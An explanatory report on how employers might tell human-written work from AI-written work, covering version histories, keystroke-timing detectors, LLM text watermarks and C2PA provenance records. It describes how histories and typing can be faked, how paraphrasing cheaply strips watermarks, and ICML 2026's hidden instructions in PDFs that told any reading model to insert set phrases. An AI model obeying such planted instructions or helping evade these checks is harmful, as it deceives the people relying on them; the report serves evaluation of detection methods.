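The manager still has 380 words to ask about. The employee may have written them herself on a train, had a chatbot reword her own draft, which the rule allows, or had it write the section from a one-line request. If she used the company's chatbot, its log would show whether it reworded her draft or wrote the section. Otherwise, the manager knows which passage to ask about but can't tell from the version history how she produced it.

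Some newer tools would make this easier. In *IRIS*, Zhou, Chen and Chung (2026) present a version history that uses keystroke logs to infer when a writer was planning or revising, so that she can filter the history by activity or topic. They designed it to help writers reflect on their own work. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes Reactant, a tool that records the origin of each word and each request the writer made to the AI. Its developers traced a passage in their own paper's introduction, which began with a request for three advantages of the tool and later gained an example and a corrected source. An employer that allows AI only for polishing needs this kind of record because it includes what the writer asked for, but it covers only the AI help obtained through Reactant.

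### Tools that label each passage

Replaying a document takes time, so some products summarize its history instead. The best known is Grammarly Authorship, launched in August 2024. The writer switches it on in a new document, and a browser extension tracks text as it is added. The extension also reads the browser's clipboard, so it can often identify whether pasted text came from ChatGPT, a site such as Wikipedia or an unknown source. According to Grammarly (2024), the tool distinguishes typed text from pasted text, and ordinary grammar corrections from changes made by its own generative AI. The report gives percentages, a color-coded copy of the text and a replay.

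According to Grammarly, the writer's data stays encrypted on her own device until she generates a report, which she can preview before sharing and withdraw later. Because she controls the record, it works more as evidence she can produce if accused than as a way to monitor her.

In November 2025 the website Plagiarism Today tested the tool in *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content*.

| What the tester did in Google Docs | How Authorship labeled the text |
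|---|---|
| Wrote an article himself | 95% human, 2% copied, 3% unknown |
| Pasted an essay from ChatGPT | AI-generated, from ChatGPT |
| Pasted an article from a website | Copied from that site |
| Had Google's Gemini generate an essay inside the document | 100% unknown |
| Put the Gemini essay through Grammarly's own "Humanize" feature | 75% typed by a human |

The Gemini essay was labeled unknown because nobody had typed or pasted it. The 3% of unknown text in the tester's own article was its first sentence, which he had written in another program. An honest writer and a chatbot user can therefore get the same label, although the amounts of unknown text here were very different.

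The last result was worse because the headline figure was wrong. The small print listed the 75% as rephrased by Grammarly's AI and 0% as typed, but the report colored the text green, as it does human writing. Someone who checked the writing time would have seen that the essay took a minute or two. The tester concluded that the writing time and the replay were far more useful than the percentages.

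The product has changed since then, though it is unclear how much. Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, told Plagiarism Today that it was changing how reports display humanized text and working on labeling Gemini's text correctly, and hoped to release both changes the following week. Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship*, a review updated in April 2026, reports that the tool can now track agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as editing on its own. In the reviewer's tests, it correctly identified typed text, AI text and pasted quotations. The reviewer does not mention trying Gemini inside the document or the Humanize feature, so it remains unclear whether Superhuman fixed either problem. An employer could repeat both tests in a few minutes before relying on the tool.

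Grammarly said in 2024 that Authorship is not AI detection, but Plagiarism Today found that the tool looked for AI patterns in text of unknown origin and missed many passages that Gemini had written. Authorship's labels are strong evidence when they are based on the clipboard but have all the weaknesses of a detector when they are based on the wording, so whoever reads the report needs to know which kind each label is.

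### Pauses, bursts and deletions

The reviewer for Tech & Learning pointed out that a student could generate an essay and type it out by hand, and Authorship would then show a long typing session. Keystroke researchers try to catch this by measuring typing patterns, which differ between composing and copying.

People composing text pause to decide what to write next, type in bursts and go back to revise, whereas people copying already know what comes next. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference with two groups of paid online workers. The first group wrote argumentative essays in up to 30 minutes, before ChatGPT existed. The second group copied out 500 of the better essays, with the original on the same screen.

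| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (ignoring those under 0.2 seconds) | 1.6 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Total time in pauses of 2 seconds or more | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Pauses in the middle of a word | 409 | 765 |

The copyists paused more often within words, probably because they could remember only a little of the original at a time. They also typed for about twice as long between revisions.

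The researchers trained several programs on 70% of the essays, using 65 such measurements, and tested them on the other 300. The best program classified all but three correctly (99%). According to the paper's text, it mistook two composed essays for copies and one copy for a composed essay. The paper's table reverses these numbers, but only the text's version fits a test set with 150 essays of each kind.

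On that version, the false positive rate was 1.3%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4% because there were so few essays. Half of the test essays were copies, far more than most employers would expect. If 2% of 1,000 reports were copies, the program would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about 13 honest ones.

The two composed essays that the program misclassified had almost no insertions, and one had no deletions. Crossley and colleagues suggest that the writers may have used an early AI model, or may have planned carefully and then written fluently. An experienced employee writing a routine monthly report could easily type the same way.

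Nobody in the study was trying to deceive anyone. The researchers told the copyists to reproduce the text exactly, and discarded logs that showed any irrelevant activity. An employee who wanted a copied report to look composed would pause, delete and rephrase. The participants also wrote each essay in one sitting, whereas people often write reports over several days. Crossley and colleagues cite an earlier study of 36 people that compared a copied fable with short emails, which are closer to office writing than timed essays are. The accuracy in that study was only 78%.

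*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) draws on data with more than 136 million keystroke events, all from 168,000 people who were copying text. The data therefore show what copying looks like, but not how it differs from composing. The paper's own test used the logs of 4,971 essay writers. These logs probably came from the same collection as Crossley's essays, so the two results are probably not fully independent.

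Condrey's main idea is to compare each pause with the difficulty of the word that follows. Someone composing should hesitate before an unexpected word or a complicated phrase, because she is still working it out, while a copyist's speed depends mostly on how well she types. To measure this, a program gives each word a score *c* for how surprising or complex it is, and records the pause *t* before it. It then ranks the words by *c* and by *t* and calculates how closely the two rankings agree:

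*ρ* = correlation between the rank of *c* and the rank of *t*, over all words in the document

A *ρ* of 1 means the longest pauses always come before the hardest words, and 0 means there is no relationship. Condrey reports typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and under 0.15 for copying. Because *ρ* compares a writer's pauses with one another, a slow typist doesn't automatically look suspicious.

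The test combined a rough version of this measure with six simpler ones and scored 0.83 on a scale called AUC. This means that, given one genuine log and one false log picked at random, the program would rate the genuine one higher 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is well below 99%, and far too weak to justify accusing anyone. Some of the false logs imitated human timing, which Crossley's did not, and Condrey writes that simple copying and pasting was much easier to catch. But Condrey doesn't explain how the false logs were made and works for Writerslogic, a company named on the paper, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

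Condrey also cites a 2025 study by Mehta and colleagues, in which programs distinguished real composition from retyped AI text very accurately, while human judges did no better than chance. A manager's impression that the typing in a replay looks wrong may therefore be unreliable, even if the manager feels sure of it.

These methods are also untested on many of the people an employer would apply them to. Condrey lists slow typists, second-language writers, people with motor impairments, people who use screen readers and anyone typing on a phone. Stress and tiredness also affect timing, and someone who dictates leaves no keystrokes. One study of large writing assessments found negligible differences in fairness between demographic groups, except for a small one by gender, but the writers were taking tests.

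### How people fake a history

The simplest way to fake a history is to retype AI text. The history then tends to show steady growth from top to bottom with few deletions, though a careful person can add some. Condrey estimates that faking a convincing history for a 1,500-word document would take 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as writing it, which would remove most of the reason to cheat. The estimate doesn't come from an experiment, and it assumes that a person does the typing.

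Software can also imitate human typing. In earlier work, Condrey found that forged timing fooled five programs at least 99.8% of the time. Those programs relied on typing rhythm, which a forger can copy from published statistics without understanding the text. Condrey argues that pauses matched to meaning are much harder to forge, and knows of no attack that has done so. That may change, because a language model can calculate which words are surprising and could also be used to place the pauses.

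Simulated typing may still look odd beside other records. A document might grow at an even pace for three hours without the writer returning to an earlier paragraph, or keep growing while she was presenting to a client. It might contain figures from a spreadsheet she had not yet opened. None of this is conclusive, since clocks can be wrong and colleagues share accounts, but the writer can be asked to explain it.

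AI that works inside the document is a harder problem, because staff can use it without deceiving anyone. 9to5Google (2026) reports that Gemini's suggested edits in Google Docs stay private until the user approves them, and Google (2026) describes Gemini rewriting an introduction to answer a colleague's comments. Releasebot's *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, adds that Gemini can write a full first draft from a person's files and emails, and that outside programs have been able to suggest edits since September 2026.

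Google's help page on version history doesn't explain how accepted suggestions appear there. If they appear under the name of the person who accepted them, the history would accurately show who changed the document but not who wrote the words. An employer can check by having Gemini write a paragraph in a test document, accepting it and looking at the history. The AI service's own logs, like the Claude logs that Dartmouth's committee used, would be better evidence than the version history or a replay of the typing.

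### Why a missing history proves little

A detailed history is good evidence for a writer, because few people would go to the trouble of faking one. A missing history is weak evidence against her, because honest people often lose their drafts. As an invented example, if 95% of rule-breakers couldn't produce a usable history, and half of honest writers couldn't either because they drafted offline, copied the file or pasted from their notes, a missing history would nearly double the odds that she broke the rules.

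- A missing history is then only 1.9 times as common among rule-breakers as among honest writers (95% against 50%).
- A full history is 10 times as common among honest writers as among rule-breakers (50% against 5%).

The second figure depends on how hard histories are to fake. If simulated typing let 30% of rule-breakers fake a convincing history, a full history would be only 1.7 times as common among honest writers as among rule-breakers, and it would hardly help an innocent person. This evidence could therefore lose value quickly as typing simulators improve.

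The first figure depends on what the employer has told its staff. If it asks everyone to draft in the company's editor and keep the history, and only 10% of honest writers then fail to, a missing history becomes 9.5 times as common among staff who broke the rules on AI as among honest writers. But an employee who ignored the instruction has broken a rule about keeping drafts, which doesn't prove that they used AI. Without such an instruction, an employer that demands a history, as NeurIPS did in its appeals, mostly learns which people write online.

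### Software commits

Programmers have a more formal record, but it doesn't show who composed the code. Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes to code, stores each change as a commit with a name, an email address, a time and a short description. Programmers set the name and address themselves, and Git doesn't check them. A cryptographic signature can show that the commit came from someone with a particular key, which helps identify who submitted the code. But if an AI agent writes a thousand lines and a programmer commits them under her name, the record looks the same as if she had typed every line. Some coding assistants add a line to the commit that names the tool as co-author, which is good evidence that AI took part. Users can delete the line or switch it off, so its absence doesn't prove that the code was written without AI. Most commits also contain a finished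 piece of work, without the pauses and false starts that led to it.

### Consent, retention and the law on typing logs

Reading an existing version history is less intrusive than installing a keystroke logger, but data protection law can apply to both. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a record of a named employee's typing is personal data. The employer needs a legal ground for collecting it, must tell staff what it collects and why, may collect no more than the purpose requires, and must delete it when the purpose ends. An employer that kept a history for collaboration can use it in an investigation only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one or has its own legal ground.

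European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to having their typing logged, because it is hard to refuse an employer. Employers therefore usually have to show that their interest in the log outweighs the intrusion. They must also write an assessment before starting any systematic monitoring that is likely to put people at high risk. If they log typing covertly, they may be unable to use the evidence. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use evidence from a keylogger on a web developer's computer, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of him when it installed the software.

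Typing rhythm can also identify a person, and the GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify people. California's consumer privacy law counts keystroke patterns as biometric information if they contain identifying information. A program that only distinguishes composing from copying doesn't identify anyone, but the log it needs could be used to do so.

Condrey's answer is to record when keys were pressed but not which keys, and to round the gaps down to the nearest 5 milliseconds, so a gap of 103 milliseconds becomes 100. Rounding barely changes the long pauses that matter for composition, but it makes the record of fine typing rhythm less precise. This may not protect people much. Condrey cites a study in which even coarser rounding, to 15 milliseconds, raised the error rate of identifying typists by only 4.2%, and the paper's own estimate of the privacy gained is a projection,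 not a measurement. An employer should treat even a rounded log as personal data. A log that includes the text, as Crossley's did, is more sensitive because it also preserves everything the writer deleted.

Condrey proposes that writers opt in to recording, that they can pause it, delete it and export a copy, and that anyone who declines can show authorship another way, such as by explaining the work in person. Condrey also proposes deleting the raw timing data as soon as someone has made a decision and keeping only a summary score. That is too soon for a workplace, because an employee who appeals would have only the disputed score to examine. The employer could keep the log until the appeal period ends and then delete it.

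## Watermarks and hidden instructions

An employee can fake a version history by typing out a chatbot's report, but the words are still the chatbot's. The company that runs the chatbot can watermark those words by hiding a pattern in them as it generates them. The watermark adds no hidden characters, so it survives retyping, pasting and a change of font. Detecting it requires the secret key used to create it, and in late 2026 few employers can get a document checked against such a key.

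### How a green list works

The best-known method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and then picking the next token partly at random, favoring those with high scores. The green-list method adds three steps before each pick:

1. A program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
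2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which might hold a quarter of the tokens, and a red list that holds the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.

Suppose a chatbot could continue "the deliveries were" with "late", "delayed" or "overdue". If only "delayed" is on the green list, it becomes more likely. A bonus of 2, which the researchers tested, makes each green token about seven times as likely relative to each red one. The program divides the words into green and red again for the next word, so no word is always green and readers don't notice the watermark. Where only one word makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus has little effect, so the text carries almost no watermark at that point.

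Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a passage has *T* tokens and the green list holds a share *g* of the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know the key will land on green about *gT* times by luck. The checker compares that with *G*, the number of green tokens actually in the passage:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected by chance. A passage of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, with a green share of 0.25 would have about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the passage has 100, *z* is about 8.2, and the probability that a person would use that many by chance is far below one in a billion.

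Now suppose the employee replaces half the words, scattered through the passage. Each token's list depends on the token before it, so the pattern survives only where she kept both tokens, in about a quarter of the places. Half of the tokens there are still green, and a quarter of the others are green by chance, for a total of about 62. This lowers *z* to about 2.0, which roughly one human text in forty would reach by chance.

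Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when *z* exceeds 4. At that threshold, with a green share of one half, they caught 98.4% of about 500 passages of 200 tokens. Most of the passages they missed were predictable text, which the model had often memorized. Short passages are also harder to catch, because *z* grows with the square root of *T*. If half the tokens are green when a quarter would be expected by chance, a passage needs at least 48 tokens to reach 4, so the test would usually miss a two-line email.

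### Why false alarms can be rarer

Human-written text exceeds the threshold of 4 about three times in 100,000. At that rate, the company in the earlier example, which screens 2,000 documents a year, would falsely flag a document about once every 17 years.

Style detectors can't offer this, because people's styles resemble a chatbot's to different degrees. With a watermark, the key determines which words count as green, regardless of how anyone writes. A second-language writer with a small vocabulary or an engineer who writes formulaic reports should use green words as often as anyone else. Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a report that uses the full name fifty times gets fifty green words from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence once, which would matter for company documents full of standard clauses.

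The false positive rate also depends on the chosen detection threshold. OpenAI tested its watermark at a target rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). At that rate, the same company would get about 20 false flags a year if nobody used AI, which is worse than Pangram's results on unaided human text. A stricter threshold would cut the false flags but miss more marked text.

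### What SynthID does differently

Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each token by a tournament instead of raising the scores of favored words. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the steps. The model draws several candidates for the next token, say eight, from its ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. A function of the key and the preceding tokens gives each candidate a number between 0 and 1. The program pairs the candidates, and the one with the higher number in each pair wins. It repeats this with new numbers for the four winners, then for the last two, and the final winner becomes the next token.

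To check a text, a program recalculates the numbers. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, because the numbers are random and a human writer's choices don't depend on them. Watermarked text scores higher, because when the tournament compares two different words, the winner's number averages two-thirds. If all eight candidates are the same word, the tournament changes nothing and adds no watermark.

The green-list method makes some words more common than they would be in the model's normal output. SynthID's gentler setting does not, because it draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and selects each word as often, on average, as the model would have. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain that this guarantee holds for a single response, but repeated answers to the same prompt can become more alike. SynthID's stronger setting does distort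 the text. In the paper's tests of the public version of SynthID on two open-weight models, the mark changed prose no more than a different random seed did. In code, detection was close to chance.

SynthID's checker can also be a trained classifier. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects that option for legal uses because a classifier's output depends on the texts it was trained on, and instead tests for the mark with a score like *z*. An employer would need to know which kind of checker produced a result before relying on it.

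### Short, predictable and reworded texts

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, sorts the vocabulary into blocks and uses a key to steer the model's word choices among them. The key may control only a limited share of the model's randomness. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector missed the watermark in roughly one in five 200-token passages about psychology and one in twenty 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower in mathematics, where there are fewer ways to phrase things. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

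That is much worse than early work suggested. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a 1,000-token text would still score 6.3 after an attacker who knew the key changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible. Their example used the strictest form of the watermark, which bans red words altogether and makes the prose awkward. Commercial watermarks have to restrict word choice less, so their signal is weaker to begin with.

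Editing may also remove a textGrain watermark more easily than some of its rivals. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that when word choice is limited, more of the mark has to survive editing for it to be detected than under two older kinds of watermark. Ignoring constants, in a 10,000-token text where the model's most likely next word has about a 90% chance throughout, a checker would need the mark to survive in roughly 10% of places for textGrain and 3% for the others. The result applies to very long texts, so it only suggests what might happen with a two-page memo.

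Rewording with a second AI model is quicker than doing it by hand. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark on two open-weight models and had another model paraphrase the marked texts. The paraphrases largely kept the meaning, but detection fell to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for the other. Search Engine Journal describes an attack that defeated seven recent methods almost completely for $0.88 per million tokens. At that price, rewording a 1,000-word report costs about a tenth of a cent. The article discusses Claude's mark, but the attack's developers didn't test it on Claude.

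### Who marks text, and who can check it

By 2024, OpenAI had had a working text watermark for about two years but had not released it. Willison (2024), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that 69% of ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed expected false accusations and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues write that OpenAI also worried about non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing help. The EU's AI Act, which now requires providers to mark generated text, changed the large companies' position in 2026.

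| Provider | Text it marks | Who can check pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's app and website, since 2024 | No public check |
| Anthropic | Current Claude models and many older ones, worldwide | Approved bodies such as regulators, media, researchers and educators, plus some companies checking their own Claude output |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere, text from developers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

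The Google entry relies on *Are AI Companies Watermarking Their Outputs?* (2026), a guide by the proofreading company Vappingo, which found that Google's public verification covers images, video and audio. Anthropic describes its coverage in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Only companies that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act have access to verification. An employer investigating an employee would not obviously qualify.

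OpenAI has public checking tools for images and audio but has kept its text detector off the web, citing missed watermarks and false positives. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), it calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who proposed a text watermark in 2022 while working at OpenAI, was "disappointed" that the public still had no effective tools.

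An outsider can't easily detect a watermark without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find out from prompts alone whether Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked, as Anthropic says it is. The model was repeatedly asked to write a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits, because a watermark should make the choice depend on the digits just before it. Ten versions of the test found no effect. A redesigned test found a clear effect in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. However, Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so Desyatirikov recorded the result as inconclusive. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, one of them showed a similar effect.

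Whether a model's text carries a watermark can also depend on when it was generated. In September 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as unmarked, but by 8 November it listed the model as marked. An employer checking a report that someone wrote with Haiku that summer should expect to find no watermark.

A company that runs its own model can watermark the output with SynthID-Text, software that Google has released for developers, according to Google's *SynthID*. The company would hold the key, but it would learn more from the model's logs than from the watermark.

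### What a mark proves, and what its absence does not

A detected mark is good evidence that a particular model chose many of the words, but it doesn't show who used the model or why. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic says that a mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If an employee writes a report in German and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation is marked as fully as a report Claude wrote from scratch. If Claude only corrects her commas, there may be too few new words to detect. An employer that allows translation or polishing still has to ask what she did. A mark could also come from a long passage she quoted from a supplier's AI-written email.

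Anthropic says the mark carries nothing that identifies a user or an organization. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm this, because a provider that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by seeing which key matched.

Finding no mark proves much less. The person may have written the text, or she may have used an unmarked model, reworded the output or handed in something too short to test. If she ran an open-weight model on her own computer, she could also have left the watermark out, because the software that runs the model usually adds it. Desyatirikov ran the same downloaded model with and without SynthID. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) predicts that some providers will always offer unmarked text.

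An invented example shows how lopsided this evidence is. Half of the people who break a ban on AI use a chatbot whose watermark the employer can check. The check detects 80% of watermarks and wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

- It finds a mark in 40% of the reports that broke the ban and 1% of those that kept it, so a mark is 40 times as common among the rule-breakers.
- It finds no mark in 60% of the reports that broke the ban and 99% of those that kept it, so a clean result is only about 1.7 times as common among honest writers.

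If staff who break the rules also change a quarter of the words, and the check then finds only 17% of watermarks, a clean result is only slightly more common among honest writers than among rule-breakers. A clean watermark check is therefore not proof that a person wrote the text.

### ICML 2026: the two policies and the hidden phrases

An organization that can't get a provider's watermark key can sometimes plant its own mark. In a hidden-instruction test, it hands out a document containing text that people don't see, which tells any AI model reading it to include a certain phrase in its answer. The phrase can then appear in the work of anyone who gave the document to a model and copied the answer.

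ICML did this in 2026 to the researchers who reviewed its papers. It first let them choose between two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use inside tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish the finished review, as long as the service kept the paper confidential. They could not ask the model to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or to outline or write the review.

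Authors could also insist on Policy A for their paper or allow Policy B, and ICML required any reviewer who had insisted on Policy A as an author to be willing to follow it as a reviewer. Only reviewers who had picked Policy A, or had said that either policy was acceptable, had to work under it. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI faced the ban, so the usual excuse for breaking a pledge, that the rule was unreasonable, was weaker than it would be in most workplaces.

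The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Rao, Kumar and colleagues, including Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair. The paper reports tests of several ways to hide the instruction, including writing it in another language and using a string of apparent nonsense that a program has tuned to make a model follow it. In one version, the sign that a model wrote the review is a reference to an invented researcher with a random surname.

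ICML compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. It then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to use both phrases in the review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models did so more than 80% of the time. How a model read the PDF may have affected the result.

The organizers looked for each paper's pair of phrases in its reviews, and a person checked every match, partly to rule out reviewers who were only pointing out the hidden text. They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A.

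ICML requires each paper to nominate one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer". *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, presents this rule as a way for authors to give back to the community. If a flagged reviewer was a paper's reciprocal reviewer, ICML rejected that paper. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of submissions, which also punished co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also deleted every review by the 51 people who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and removed them from the reviewer pool.

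### Why so few of the flags were likely to be wrong

For each paper, ICML drew a pair of phrases at random from about 14 billion possible pairs. A reviewer could use a few of the phrases by chance, but her review would match only if she used both of the phrases drawn for that paper. Even if each of the roughly 80,000 reviews contained ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that any of them matched its paper's pair would be about 1 in 4,000.

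As with a watermark, the writer's own style doesn't matter, because the checker chose the phrases at random. There is also no score to argue over, since a review either contains both phrases or it doesn't. A match can still have an unusual explanation. Hidden text can reach a reviewer who uses a screen reader, for example, and she might repeat a phrase without knowing where it came from. ICML was therefore right to have someone read each review.

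A match shows that a model read the paper and that some of its output reached the review. ICML said it was not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. A match was enough to prove a breach of Policy A, which banned any use of a model. Policy B let reviewers have a model read the paper, so a match would not have proved a breach.

### Why 795 is a minimum

The test caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model that followed the hidden instruction, and who then left the two phrases in. It missed anyone who rewrote the output or deleted the phrases. It also missed reviewers who broke Policy A by having a chatbot turn their own notes into a review without showing it the paper. People knew about the method for almost the whole review period, and ICML says it was easy to get around.

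Some cases would go undetected because models don't always follow the hidden instructions. If they followed them 80% of the time, 795 matches would imply about 1,000 reviews in which the reviewer was careless enough to be caught if the model complied. The 1% figure also understates the problem among reviewers who promised not to use AI, because its denominator includes reviews by people under Policy B, whom ICML did not penalize. Correcting it would require knowing what share of the reviews they wrote.

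### What an employer would face if it copied the method

An employer could hide an instruction for AI tools in a client brief, a case file or the source material for a writing test, without needing a detector or a provider's watermark key. This method suits a narrow rule, such as a ban on giving certain documents to any AI tool, because it detects when a document has been put into one. It would be a poor test of whether staff wrote their own reports, since an employee who prompts a chatbot from memory would pass.

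If a company supplies its staff with a chatbot, the instruction would also corrupt permitted work. An employee who asks the approved tool to summarize a brief would get a summary containing two odd phrases, and might send it to a client. The brief could also reach the client, whose AI would follow the instruction too. To the client's security staff this would look like prompt injection, which means planting text to manipulate someone else's AI. ICML's own *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to do this and allows the conference to reject all of an offender's papers. The organizers had a different purpose, but employees may not see much difference when their own manager plants the text.

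Hidden instructions would probably damage trust more in a workplace than at ICML, which had given its reviewers a choice of rules and defended the penalties as a way to protect "our trust in each other". Employees seldom get to choose the rule, and they have to open the documents their manager sends. If they learn that some contain traps, they have reason to be wary of all of them. The method may also stop working, because AI developers have good reasons to train their models to ignore hidden instructions.

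In Europe, the law on monitoring would apply to hidden instructions much as it does to typing logs. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read his messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether the company had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. In 2019 the court accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket, where the manager reasonably suspected serious theft and used them for ten days. Planting instructions in everyone's documents without suspecting anyone looks closer to the Romanian case. In Germany, a works council would probably also claim a say, since it has one over technical systems that can monitor staff.

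American law generally gives private employers more freedom, although New York requires written notice before they monitor staff email or internet use. It is unclear whether planting a phrase would count as monitoring. A disabled employee would have a more obvious complaint if their screen reader read the instruction aloud and they then came under suspicion.

The safest course would be to tell staff that some documents contain hidden instructions, without saying which ones. Careful people could then avoid the test, but ICML caught 506 reviewers even though its method was public.

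## Signed provenance records and the C2PA standard

Unlike a watermark, which can show that an AI model chose many of the words in a text, a signed provenance record is a log of what happens to a file. The software a person writes with keeps the log and signs it so that nobody can change it undetected. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The standard has so far been used mostly for photographs and video, and it added support for plain text only in 2026.

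### How a manifest works

The signed statements in a manifest, which C2PA calls assertions, cover a file's origin, its edits and any AI involvement, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). One assertion ties the manifest to the content by means of a hash, a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string. The program calculates

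*h* = *H*(the file, minus the excluded parts)

and stores *h* in the manifest. Some parts have to be excluded, because the manifest usually sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. Anyone who later wants to check the file recalculates *h* and compares.

The program then lists the hashes of all the assertions in a summary, called the claim, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. If an employee alters an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if she alters the claim as well, the signature no longer verifies.

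A certificate of the kind websites use links the key to a name. C2PA (2025) explains that it chose existing, well-tested technology so that other systems could easily adopt the standard. Software that checks manifests looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), C2PA's conformance program certifies the software that makes manifests, the software that checks them and the authorities that issue certificates.

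The signer is usually the company whose software made the manifest, so the certificate is more likely to name a word processor's maker than a writer. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the January 2026 version of the specification, notes that C2PA removed an "actors" field that an earlier version had. A program can still label an assertion "humanEntry", but this means only that a person typed in that assertion. Someone could easily think it means that a person wrote the document.

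### One report from first draft to PDF

In this invented example, the analyst who reports on late deliveries uses a word processor and a PDF exporter that both fully support C2PA.

| Step | What the manifest can record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday she writes a draft and saves it | The program created a new file, at this time, with this hash | Whether she composed the words or typed them from another screen |
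| On Tuesday the built-in assistant rewords two paragraphs | The program opened Monday's file, and an AI assistant edited these paragraphs | What she asked the assistant to do, unless the program adds it |
| On Wednesday she exports a PDF | The program converted Tuesday's file, with a new hash for the PDF | Anything she did in a program that doesn't make manifests |

Each manifest must begin by recording whether the file started as something new, as AI output or as an existing file that someone opened for editing. Tuesday's program keeps Monday's manifest and adds its own, so the PDF carries all three. The specification also lets a program point to a particular passage. One of its examples marks part of a Word document with the description "AI assistant edited content", and others mark a few characters in a PDF or cells in a spreadsheet.

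An employer that allows only polishing would find Tuesday's entry useful, but "edited" could mean a corrected comma or a new argument. To tell which, the manager needs Monday's file. The manifest holds that file's hash but not its text, so the employer must have kept a copy. If the copy's hash matches the one in the manifest, nobody has altered the copy since Monday.

The program's list of actions may also be incomplete, for example because an outside filter changed the file in ways the program couldn't track. The specification has a code for this, and a well-designed word processor could use it whenever someone pasted in text of unknown origin.

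### What happens when people copy the text

Photographs, PDFs and Word documents are files with room for extra data, but plain text is only a string of characters. C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text in version 2.3 of the standard, and version 2.4 has three methods for text, listed in the last three rows of this table.

| Kind of document | Where the manifest is | What happens when someone copies a passage |
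|---|---|---|
| PDF or Word file | Inside the file | The manifest stays behind |
| Web page | In the page's hidden header, or at an address the header gives | The manifest stays behind |
| Source code and similar files | In a comment block, or at an address the block gives | It travels only if the copy includes the block |
| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end | It travels only if the copy includes the end |

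The plain-text method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally tell a computer how to draw the character before them. There are 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte of the manifest. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to an email that might have 900 visible ones. C2PA advises using the method only where nothing else is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements it.

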